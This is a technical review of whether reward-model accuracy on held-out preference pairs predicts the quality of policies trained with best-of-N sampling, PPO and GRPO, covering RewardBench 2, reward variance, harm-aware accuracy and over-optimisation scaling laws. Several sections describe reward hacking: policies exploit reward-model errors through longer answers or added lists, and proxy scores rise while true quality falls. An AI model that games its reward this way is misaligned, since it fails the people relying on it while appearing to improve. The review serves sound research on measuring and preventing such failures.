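Of the two methods, best-of-N sampling takes less compute to test, because the policy generates its responses once and every reward model scores the same set. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. They took prompts from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. For each reward model, they then measured how well the policy performed when only the response that reward model scored highest was counted.

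The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers trained some of the models from the same few base models and datasets.

Among the parts of the benchmark, factuality scores had the strongest link with the average result, and mathematics scores were an especially good guide to results in mathematics and code. A developer who wants a reward model for one subject should therefore look at the matching part of a benchmark before the overall score.

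The main weakness is the choice of policy. The researchers also tried stronger policies, but those got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, even a random choice is right 94% of the time. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy whose responses vary a lot in quality, and a developer with a stronger policy may see much smaller differences between reward models.

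Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weaker link in an earlier experiment, reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They used reward models in place of people so that they would know the true quality of every response. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as how often a substitute agreed with the gold standard on pairs from RewardBench.

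To measure the outcome, they compared the policy obtained with the substitute to the one obtained with the gold standard. If *J* is a policy's average score from the gold standard, the measure is

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{J(\text{substitute's policy}) - J(\text{starting policy})}{J(\text{gold standard's policy}) - J(\text{starting policy})}$$

For example, if the starting policy averages 1, the policy trained with the gold standard averages 3, and the policy trained with the substitute averages 2.5, the substitute has produced 75% of the possible gain.

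For best-of-N sampling, the correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75, but substitutes with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The 90 combinations came from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

Accuracy again predicted results better when the test pairs resembled the task the reward model was used for. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on ordinary chat pairs.

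### Reinforcement learning experiments from 2024

Reinforcement learning changes the policy in response to the reward model's scores, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it was tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger policies.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models gave better policies than the most accurate ones. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older language model, and answered factual questions using reference passages. The researchers trained reward models based on Longformer, also an older model, for between 2 and 5,730 steps, which gave them a range of accuracies. They then trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm,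 and used separate reward models to judge the answers.

| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judging models were hardly more accurate than the best reward models in the test. A policy could therefore improve in ways its score didn't reflect, or score highly because of the judge's errors. The accuracies also measure yes-or-no classification, so they aren't directly comparable with accuracy on preference pairs.

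Another weakness is that the researchers compared many combinations of reward model and training length and picked out the top results, without reporting a correlation between accuracy and policy performance. Even if accuracy made no difference, the top result would often come from a moderately accurate reward model, because most of the models tested are neither the best nor the worst. The experiment is a reason to doubt that the most accurate reward model is always the best choice, but it is weak evidence that developers should prefer a less accurate one.

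In the same experiment with ten reward models, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and the share of the possible gain that PPO achieved, compared with 0.75 for best-of-N sampling. The relationship with PPO was less specific to the type of prompt, however. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.15 with PPO results in mathematics, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others.

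Wen and colleagues also varied the test pairs to see which gave the best predictions. Having the policy's starting model write the test responses made no consistent difference, and the quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the chosen response was among the best available and the rejected one was in the middle. For best-of-N sampling, the most informative pairs had a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one. PPO pushed the policy further towards high-quality responses, so the reward model's mistakes among those responses did more damage. Testing more responses per prompt also improved the predictions, even with the same annotation budget.

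The synthetic design makes these results cleaner than they would be for reward models used in practice. All ten reward models started from the same point and differed mainly in how many random labelling errors they learned from. Reward models used in practice also differ in size, training data and systematic biases such as a preference for length.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts, according to Malik and colleagues. One contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the other contains correct and incorrect responses to five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Frick's team compared benchmark results with policies trained by DPO.

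Lai and colleagues see the use of DPO as the main limitation, because it trains on a fixed set of responses. The reward model never scores the policy's new responses as training changes it, so the experiment is closer to testing how well a reward model labels a dataset than how it performs under PPO. Malik and colleagues raise a separate concern that the questions in the second part come from tests developers also use to evaluate policies, which could make the benchmark look more predictive than it would be on new prompts.

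### RewardBench 2 and the starting model

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured the policy's average score on nine tasks. The score was 54.1 before training. For comparison, training the same policy with DPO raised it to 60.3.

Nine of the reward models closely matched the policy. They started from Tulu models, and their training data included the preference dataset that supplied the prompts for PPO. Two others started from Tulu models but were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained the last three on flipped labels to get poor reward models for comparison.

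| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two trained only on Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The two result columns cover different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

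The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but with PPO it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a matched reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, more than 17 points below the top reward model.

The starting model seems to be the main reason held-out accuracy can fail to predict the trained policy's score. One Llama-based reward model used the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs as two Tulu-based ones. It scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 60.0 and 59.1, but its policy scored 56.4 after PPO, compared with 59.5 and 60.3. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were fine-tuned from the same base model, so coming from the same model family did not prevent the mismatch. Repeating the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy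 did not remove the gap in policy scores.

Unfamiliar prompts also lowered the policies' scores, though by less. The two reward models trained only on Skywork shared the policy's starting model, but the policies trained with them still scored 1 to 4 points below those of the matched group.

A correlation calculated from the published figures depends heavily on which reward models it includes:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
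|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 14, without the flipped labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Nine matched to the policy | 0.72 | −0.25 |

Higher benchmark scores go with better PPO results only when three deliberately bad reward models are included. Without them, the relationship is reversed, because the Llama-based reward models have the highest scores but produce the worst policies. Among the nine matched models, there is no clear relationship. Their PPO results span only 1.2 points, while their benchmark scores span 19.

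A large difference in accuracy can have little effect on the trained policy. In one pair of matched reward models, training for three epochs instead of one at a high learning rate lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 55.6 to 49.8 and the best-of-16 result from 51.5 to 48.0. The result after PPO fell only from 60.7 to 60.2.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Malik and colleagues ran on the same reward models, shows the same pattern as RewardBench 2. Among the 14 models without flipped labels, scores on the human-preference part correlate at 0.88 with best-of-16 results but at −0.29 with PPO results. For the part with correct and incorrect answers, the correlations are 0.85 and −0.72.

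This experiment supports the finding by Wen and colleagues that accuracy is a better guide to best-of-N sampling than to PPO. It also offers another explanation for older experiments in which a more accurate reward model gave a worse policy. The accurate model may have been a poor match for the policy, in which case deliberately choosing a less accurate one would not help.

It is less clear why a shared starting model matters. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured responses written by their own base model or a closely related one. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward Tulu for sounding more like Llama, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

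The evidence for the effect is strong within this setup but narrow, because it comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models. For each reward model, the researchers also reported the best saved version of the policy across several training settings, which may hide differences in how easily training went wrong. Their practical advice still seems sound. They recommend that developers using PPO copy the training recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard and apply it to a model related to the policy, instead of downloading the top model itself.

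### Larger reward models in Nemotron-Cascade

The NVIDIA report *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) compared reward models of different sizes, all trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct with the Bradley-Terry loss on 82,000 preference pairs. It used each one to train the same policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, by reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
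| 7 billion parameters | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

Their main outcome was ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. They also used a version with style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. Under style control, the policy trained with the largest reward model did best, and those trained with smaller ones did noticeably worse. The policy trained with the largest model also scored about 3 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition than the one trained with the smallest. Results on code differed by less than a point.

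The 7-billion-parameter reward model had a problem with answer length. The policy trained with it did much better on ordinary ArenaHard than on the version with style control, and its scores rose during training as its answers grew longer. Answer lengths were far more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The two reward models differed by about three points on RewardBench, which did not measure this large difference in behaviour.

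Reward models with low RewardBench scores typically gave poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not always give the best. The researchers suggest that scores above 90 are too close to the maximum for small gains to mean much. With 2,985 pairs and an accuracy around 93%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.9 points, so the benchmark can't reliably separate the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

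*RewardBench* (2024) uses pairs in which one answer is worse for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. A reward model can learn to detect most of these flaws and still give long answers too high a score when a policy starts producing them.

The size comparison doesn't isolate accuracy, because a larger reward model may also generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Another part of the report holds the reward model fixed and changes the reinforcement learning instead. All three runs below used the smallest reward model:

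| Training method | Step of the best saved policy | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged over responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Loss averaged over responses, limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging over tokens gives long responses more influence than averaging over responses, which weights each one equally. Limiting the rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces the effect of extreme scores. These changes raised the ArenaHard result by about 4 points, although the reward model and its accuracy stayed the same. Training with the largest reward model was stable without these changes.

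Wang, Lee and colleagues independently support one of the RewardBench 2 findings, having seen policy training become unstable, and sometimes collapse, when it used prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. They therefore drew the policy's prompts from the reward model's preference data.

The report does not provide the same support for matching the models that the reward model and policy start from. Its final 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies started from the newer Qwen3 base models, but their reward model was based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Training with this reward model still improved scores on nearly every benchmark. A matched reward model might have done better, but the report includes no comparison.

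### Judges that write out their reasoning

Two papers from February 2026 tested accuracy with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning and aren't scalar Bradley-Terry models. The results are still relevant because developers compare these models using the same held-out pairs.

Lai and colleagues began with two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were almost equal:

| Test pairs | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
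|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preferences | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Two Qwen3-8B policies were trained under the same conditions, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. But on tests of general questions, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

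The researchers then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether the judges had good reasons for their correct verdicts by comparing each explanation with a reference. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when a user says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write more lists.

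Across the judges tested, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average result at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test pairs. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reason was also sound.

This striking contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published results for the other six judges give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 between ordinary accuracy and the policy's average. On HelpSteer3, the stricter measure's correlation is then only slightly higher than ordinary accuracy's, at 0.90 against 0.81. With so few judges, all these correlations are very uncertain. The best conclusion is that ordinary accuracy can miss a serious fault in an individual judge, as it did with RRM-32B, not that it is always nearly useless.

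*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One rewarded the judge for a correct verdict. The other also required a correct verdict, but gave a larger reward when the judge's reasons matched those of human annotators. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy from the 30-billion-parameter base model and tested both policies on the second version of ArenaHard.

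| Judge used for training | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The confidence intervals overlap for the difficult prompts, so that difference could be due to chance. The 7-point difference in creative writing is much clearer.

The judge that gave the better policy was also more accurate, so this result isn't evidence that accuracy fails to predict the better policy. That judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% for the other version, and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 75.7%. Training on reasons produced a better judge, but the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of higher accuracy.

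A scalar reward model doesn't write reasons, so tests for length and style bias are the nearest equivalent.

### Where the results agree and conflict

In all the experiments, a very inaccurate reward model was a bad choice. In the two that tested both best-of-N sampling and PPO, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of PPO. The experiments' results conflict on how much accuracy helps a developer choose among several reasonably good reward models for reinforcement learning.

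| Experiment | Main difference between the reward models | Judge of the policy | Link between accuracy and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Training steps | Other reward models | Best policies at moderate accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of flipped labels | Gold-standard reward model | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues, nine matched models | Data and training settings | Nine benchmark tasks | −0.25 |
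| Wang, Lee and colleagues | Size | Mainly a language model | Largest model best, small gains unreliable |
| Lai and colleagues | Size and training method | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Part of the conflict probably comes from the range of accuracies. A correlation shrinks when all the reward models are similar, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If the spread of their scores is *k* times as large as in the original group, and the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a correlation of *r* becomes

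$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

The best-of-N correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.40 among reward models whose accuracy scores were only a quarter as spread out. The HelpSteer3 accuracies in *R-Align* range only from about 73% to 76%, so a weak correlation there is not surprising. But a narrow range can't make a positive relationship negative, so it doesn't explain the negative relationship among the Llama-based models in the RewardBench 2 experiment.

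How well accuracy predicts the policy probably also depends on the source of the reward model's errors. Wen and colleagues varied the number of random mistakes in the reward models' training labels, and accuracy measures the effect of such mistakes well. The other experiments varied the starting model, the size or the training data, which can change how a reward model scores unfamiliar responses without changing its accuracy much. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models, which focus on their shortcomings, predict policy results better than average scores do.

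The choice of judge can also change how well held-out accuracy appears to predict the trained policy's quality. If a language model judges the policy, longer answers can look like an improvement until researchers control for style. If another reward model judges it, the result depends on how accurate that model is and whether it shares the tested reward model's mistakes.

Finally, the experiments differed in how they trained their policies. Malik and colleagues used a penalty and reported the best saved policy, which leaves out any later decline and so could make reward models look more alike. Wen and colleagues used no penalty, and Lai and colleagues followed one policy until it collapsed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that judging a reward model by its policy also tests the training algorithm, the policy's architecture,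 the amount of compute and other settings. To isolate the effect of accuracy, an experiment would have to hold all of these fixed and train several policies with each reward model to measure how much repeated runs differ.

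## Why equally accurate reward models can produce different policies

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models and used ArmoRM, another reward model, as the measure of true quality. On pairs from the training prompts, one of the 13, an InternLM2 model, was 82.8% accurate, and another, a Skywork model, was 82.6% accurate. When the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training with the InternLM2 model lowered average quality by 1.95 points, while training with the Skywork model raised it by 0.39. When the policy was OLMo-2-1B-SFT, both raised average quality, the InternLM2 model by 0.28 points and the Skywork model by 0.24.

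Accuracy counts every mistake equally and ignores how far apart the two responses' scores are. It also depends on which responses the held-out set contains and on labels that may be wrong. For any of these reasons, equally accurate reward models can produce different policies.

### Where the mistakes fall

Suppose a prompt has four responses worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reward model A swaps the two worst, and model B swaps the two best. Each orders five of the six pairs correctly, but best-of-4 sampling returns the response worth 4 with model A and the one worth 3 with model B. The table gives the average value of the selected response when the policy draws only some of the four, without repeats:

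| Responses drawn | Perfect model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

With two responses, the models do equally well because each makes one mistake that loses one point. With more responses, the two worst are rarely the top candidates, so model A's mistake hardly matters and model B's matters more.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how many points a mistake loses. If the best response were worth 10 points instead of 4, model B's mistake would lose 7 points and model A's would still lose 1.

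A best-of-N trial with independent judges exposes this problem. The policy writes 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and each reward model picks one response per prompt. Where the picks differ, judges compare them without knowing which model made which pick. The judges can be people or a language model from another family, but they shouldn't share the reward models' training data, or they may approve of the same mistakes.

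If the judges rate every response, one batch of *M* responses per prompt gives the result for every *N* up to *M*. With the responses sorted from lowest to highest score, the one in position *i* is the top scorer among *N* random draws with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Weighting the judges' ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality at each *N*. If expected quality rises until *N* = 4 and then falls, the reward model probably makes its mistakes among the responses it scores highest.

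### How far apart the scores are

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. But they prove that such a model can do worse than a very inaccurate one in policy-gradient training.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. A higher logit makes the response more likely. A small policy-gradient step changes the logit of response *y* in proportion to

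$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

where π(*y*) is the probability of the response, *r*(*y*) its score and *r̄* the policy's average score. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every change is close to zero, even if their order is perfect.

For example, take the four responses again and suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of them:

| True value | Score from model C | Score from model D |
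|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Model C orders all six pairs correctly, while model D orders only three correctly. Yet the first small step with model D raises the policy's average true value 29 times as much as the first small step with model C, because D scores the best response much higher than the others. Low accuracy itself is not an advantage, since another model that orders three pairs correctly could score a bad response much higher than the others instead.

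Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound also applies to raising true quality, but the proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

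Experiments on Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, tested the idea, again with ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs generated by the policy. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
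|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers scaled each model's scores to an overall variance of 1. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts.

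Training on the shrunken version of ArmoRM improved quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model also beat training on ArmoRM's unshrunken scores. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs.

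The correlation with variance was weaker, at 0.26 to 0.41, in four further versions of the experiment that changed the starting policy, the measure of quality or the scaling. A reward model can also have high variance because it confidently prefers the wrong responses. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it never gave the largest gain in quality. It ordered only 64–68% of the policies' responses correctly.

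Reward variance depends on the policy, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Of the four public reward models, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned, but narrowly the smallest for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

#### What normalising within a group changes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular policy-gradient method, usually subtracts the prompt's average score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores. This removes most of the disadvantage of small gaps. In the example, model C's scores become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, while model D's become 1.73, −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. The first step now improves the policy about 1.3 times as much with model C as with model D.

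Dividing by each group's standard deviation would also undo the shrinking in the Pythia experiment, except for the effect of the small constant that implementations often add to avoid dividing by zero. Razin and colleagues instead scaled each reward model once across all prompts, so the reward gaps that had been shrunk on some prompts stayed small relative to those on other prompts.

But normalising gives a group whose scores differ by 0.001 the same influence as one whose scores differ by 3. If the small differences come from rounding or from features unrelated to quality, the policy trains on this noise as strongly as on real differences in quality. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying all the scores by a constant also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In their preliminary tests, such scaling didn't change the pattern of results.

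Equally accurate reward models can produce different policies even when rewards are normalised. When Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with GRPO, two public reward models each ordered 70.0% of the policy's own responses correctly. Training with one raised quality by 0.131, and training with the other raised it by 0.067. The reward model that produced the larger gain had the lower variance.

A developer can check for small gaps by measuring the score variance on each prompt. The developer scores about ten responses from the policy to each of several hundred prompts, divides the scores by the reward model's overall standard deviation, and computes one variance per prompt. The average variance can hide a problem that affects only some prompts, as in the shrunken version of ArmoRM, so the developer should look at the whole distribution. Reading the responses to a few prompts with almost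 no variance will show whether the responses are equally good or the reward model has missed a difference.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful mistakes

A wrong score affects policy training mainly if it makes the policy write a response more or less often. Shang and colleagues use this to sort a reward model's mistakes:

| Mistake | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn to write it |
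| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall around it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is one of the best responses |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless if training is short enough |
| A mediocre response that the policy often writes gets a low score | Helpful, because the policy can reach better responses sooner |

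The surprising result in the last row follows from the formula for the logits. In one of the paper's simulations, the policy writes the best response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and bad ones the rest of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is 0. The best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre one's grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast, and the best response loses probability at first.

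Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The average falls to −0.9, the best response's logit grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre one's shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simple policy in which training on one response doesn't directly affect the logits of others. If the best and mediocre responses share features, learning to write the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one.

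A similar effect appeared in a language model. Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When each instruction earned half a point, the model could end up learning only the easier one. Rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both, but this worked in only about half of the runs because the model rarely followed both by chance.

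Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. For *n* held-out pairs,

$$\text{harm-aware accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[r_{\text{rejected},i} < \max\left(r_{\text{chosen},i},\,\bar r_i\right)\right]$$

where *r̄*<sub>i</sub> is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt, which they estimated from ten samples. If the chosen response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, strict accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts the same pair as correct if the policy's average is 0.9, but not if it is 0.3.

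They compared both measures with the gain in quality after training with each of the 13 reward models. The rank correlations below come from their published results for three of the four policies:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | About 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |

The new measure did better each time, but Shang and colleagues stress that the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have selected the best one for both Llama policies. For OLMo, it would have lost 22% of the possible gain, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy.

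The measure also failed to distinguish the two reward models described at the start of this section. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their harm-aware accuracies were 85.0% and 85.2%, although one ruined the policy and the other improved it. The measure may also become less useful as the policy improves. A strong policy's average score can be higher than the scores of most held-out responses, and almost every mistake then counts as harmless.

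Even so, the measure takes little compute, and its remaining errors are a good place to start looking for something the policy could exploit, because in each one the reward model scored the rejected response above both the chosen response and the policy's average.

### Responses the policy learns to write

A reward model's mistake on a rare response may be harmless at first but later dominate the result, because optimisation changes which responses the policy produces (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

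*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three responses whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy generates each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest.

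The policy that best balances the score against the penalty for moving away from the starting model depends on the strength of the penalty, τ. The last column gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs of different responses sampled from each policy:

| Penalty strength τ | Average score | Average quality | Accuracy on this policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.454 | 0.743 | 92% |
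| 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.559 | 0.780 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 0.626 | 0.471 | 0% |

The score rises with each row of the table, while quality rises and then falls below where it started. The reward model's accuracy would stay at 92% throughout on a held-out set sampled from the starting policy. Measuring accuracy on new pairs from the current policy reveals the problem while quality is still near its peak. The developer should sample and label a few hundred new pairs at intervals during training, as well as before it.

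Higher accuracy on the starting policy's pairs doesn't prevent this. If the third response were a hundred times rarer, the reward model would order 99.9% of those pairs correctly. The highest-scoring policy would still produce only the third response, which has a quality of 0.4, while the best possible policy would achieve 0.9. This difference of 0.5 is the policy's regret.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in 2025 that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Training error is an average over the training data, so it gives almost no weight to responses that are rare in the data, but an optimised policy may produce mostly those responses.

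A small average error in the reward model's scores can guarantee low regret if the data cover every possible response. Suppose each possible response to one prompt makes up at least a share *p* of the data, and the score is wrong by ε on average. No single error can then exceed ε/*p*. In the worst case, the reward model scores the best response too low and a bad one too high by that amount, so the regret is at most 2ε/*p*. With *p* = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.2. But a language model can write so many different responses that *p* is practically zero, which makes the limit too large to be useful.

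### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold-standard model scored the policies' responses.

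They measured the distance from the starting policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two policies' output probabilities move apart. With *d* for its square root, the gold-standard score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α describes the initial improvement and β the later decline, and their values differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks, at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-N sampling and *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at *d* = 2, or an *N* of about 150.

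Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to *N* = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold-standard scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, since it didn't improve the gold-standard score at a given distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty result may depend on the training settings.

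In one study, reward models with equal held-out loss were about equally robust to best-of-N sampling, regardless of the combination of model size and data used to reach that loss. This is evidence against large hidden differences between reward models with similar held-out performance, although the researchers call it weak. Their reward models shared an architecture and learned from labels without random noise, so they had fewer ways to differ than reward models from separate developers.

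Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best independent score, 31.2%, around step 240. That score then fell while the training reward kept rising to 72%. The rewards came from rubrics, so the figures don't transfer directly to Bradley-Terry models.

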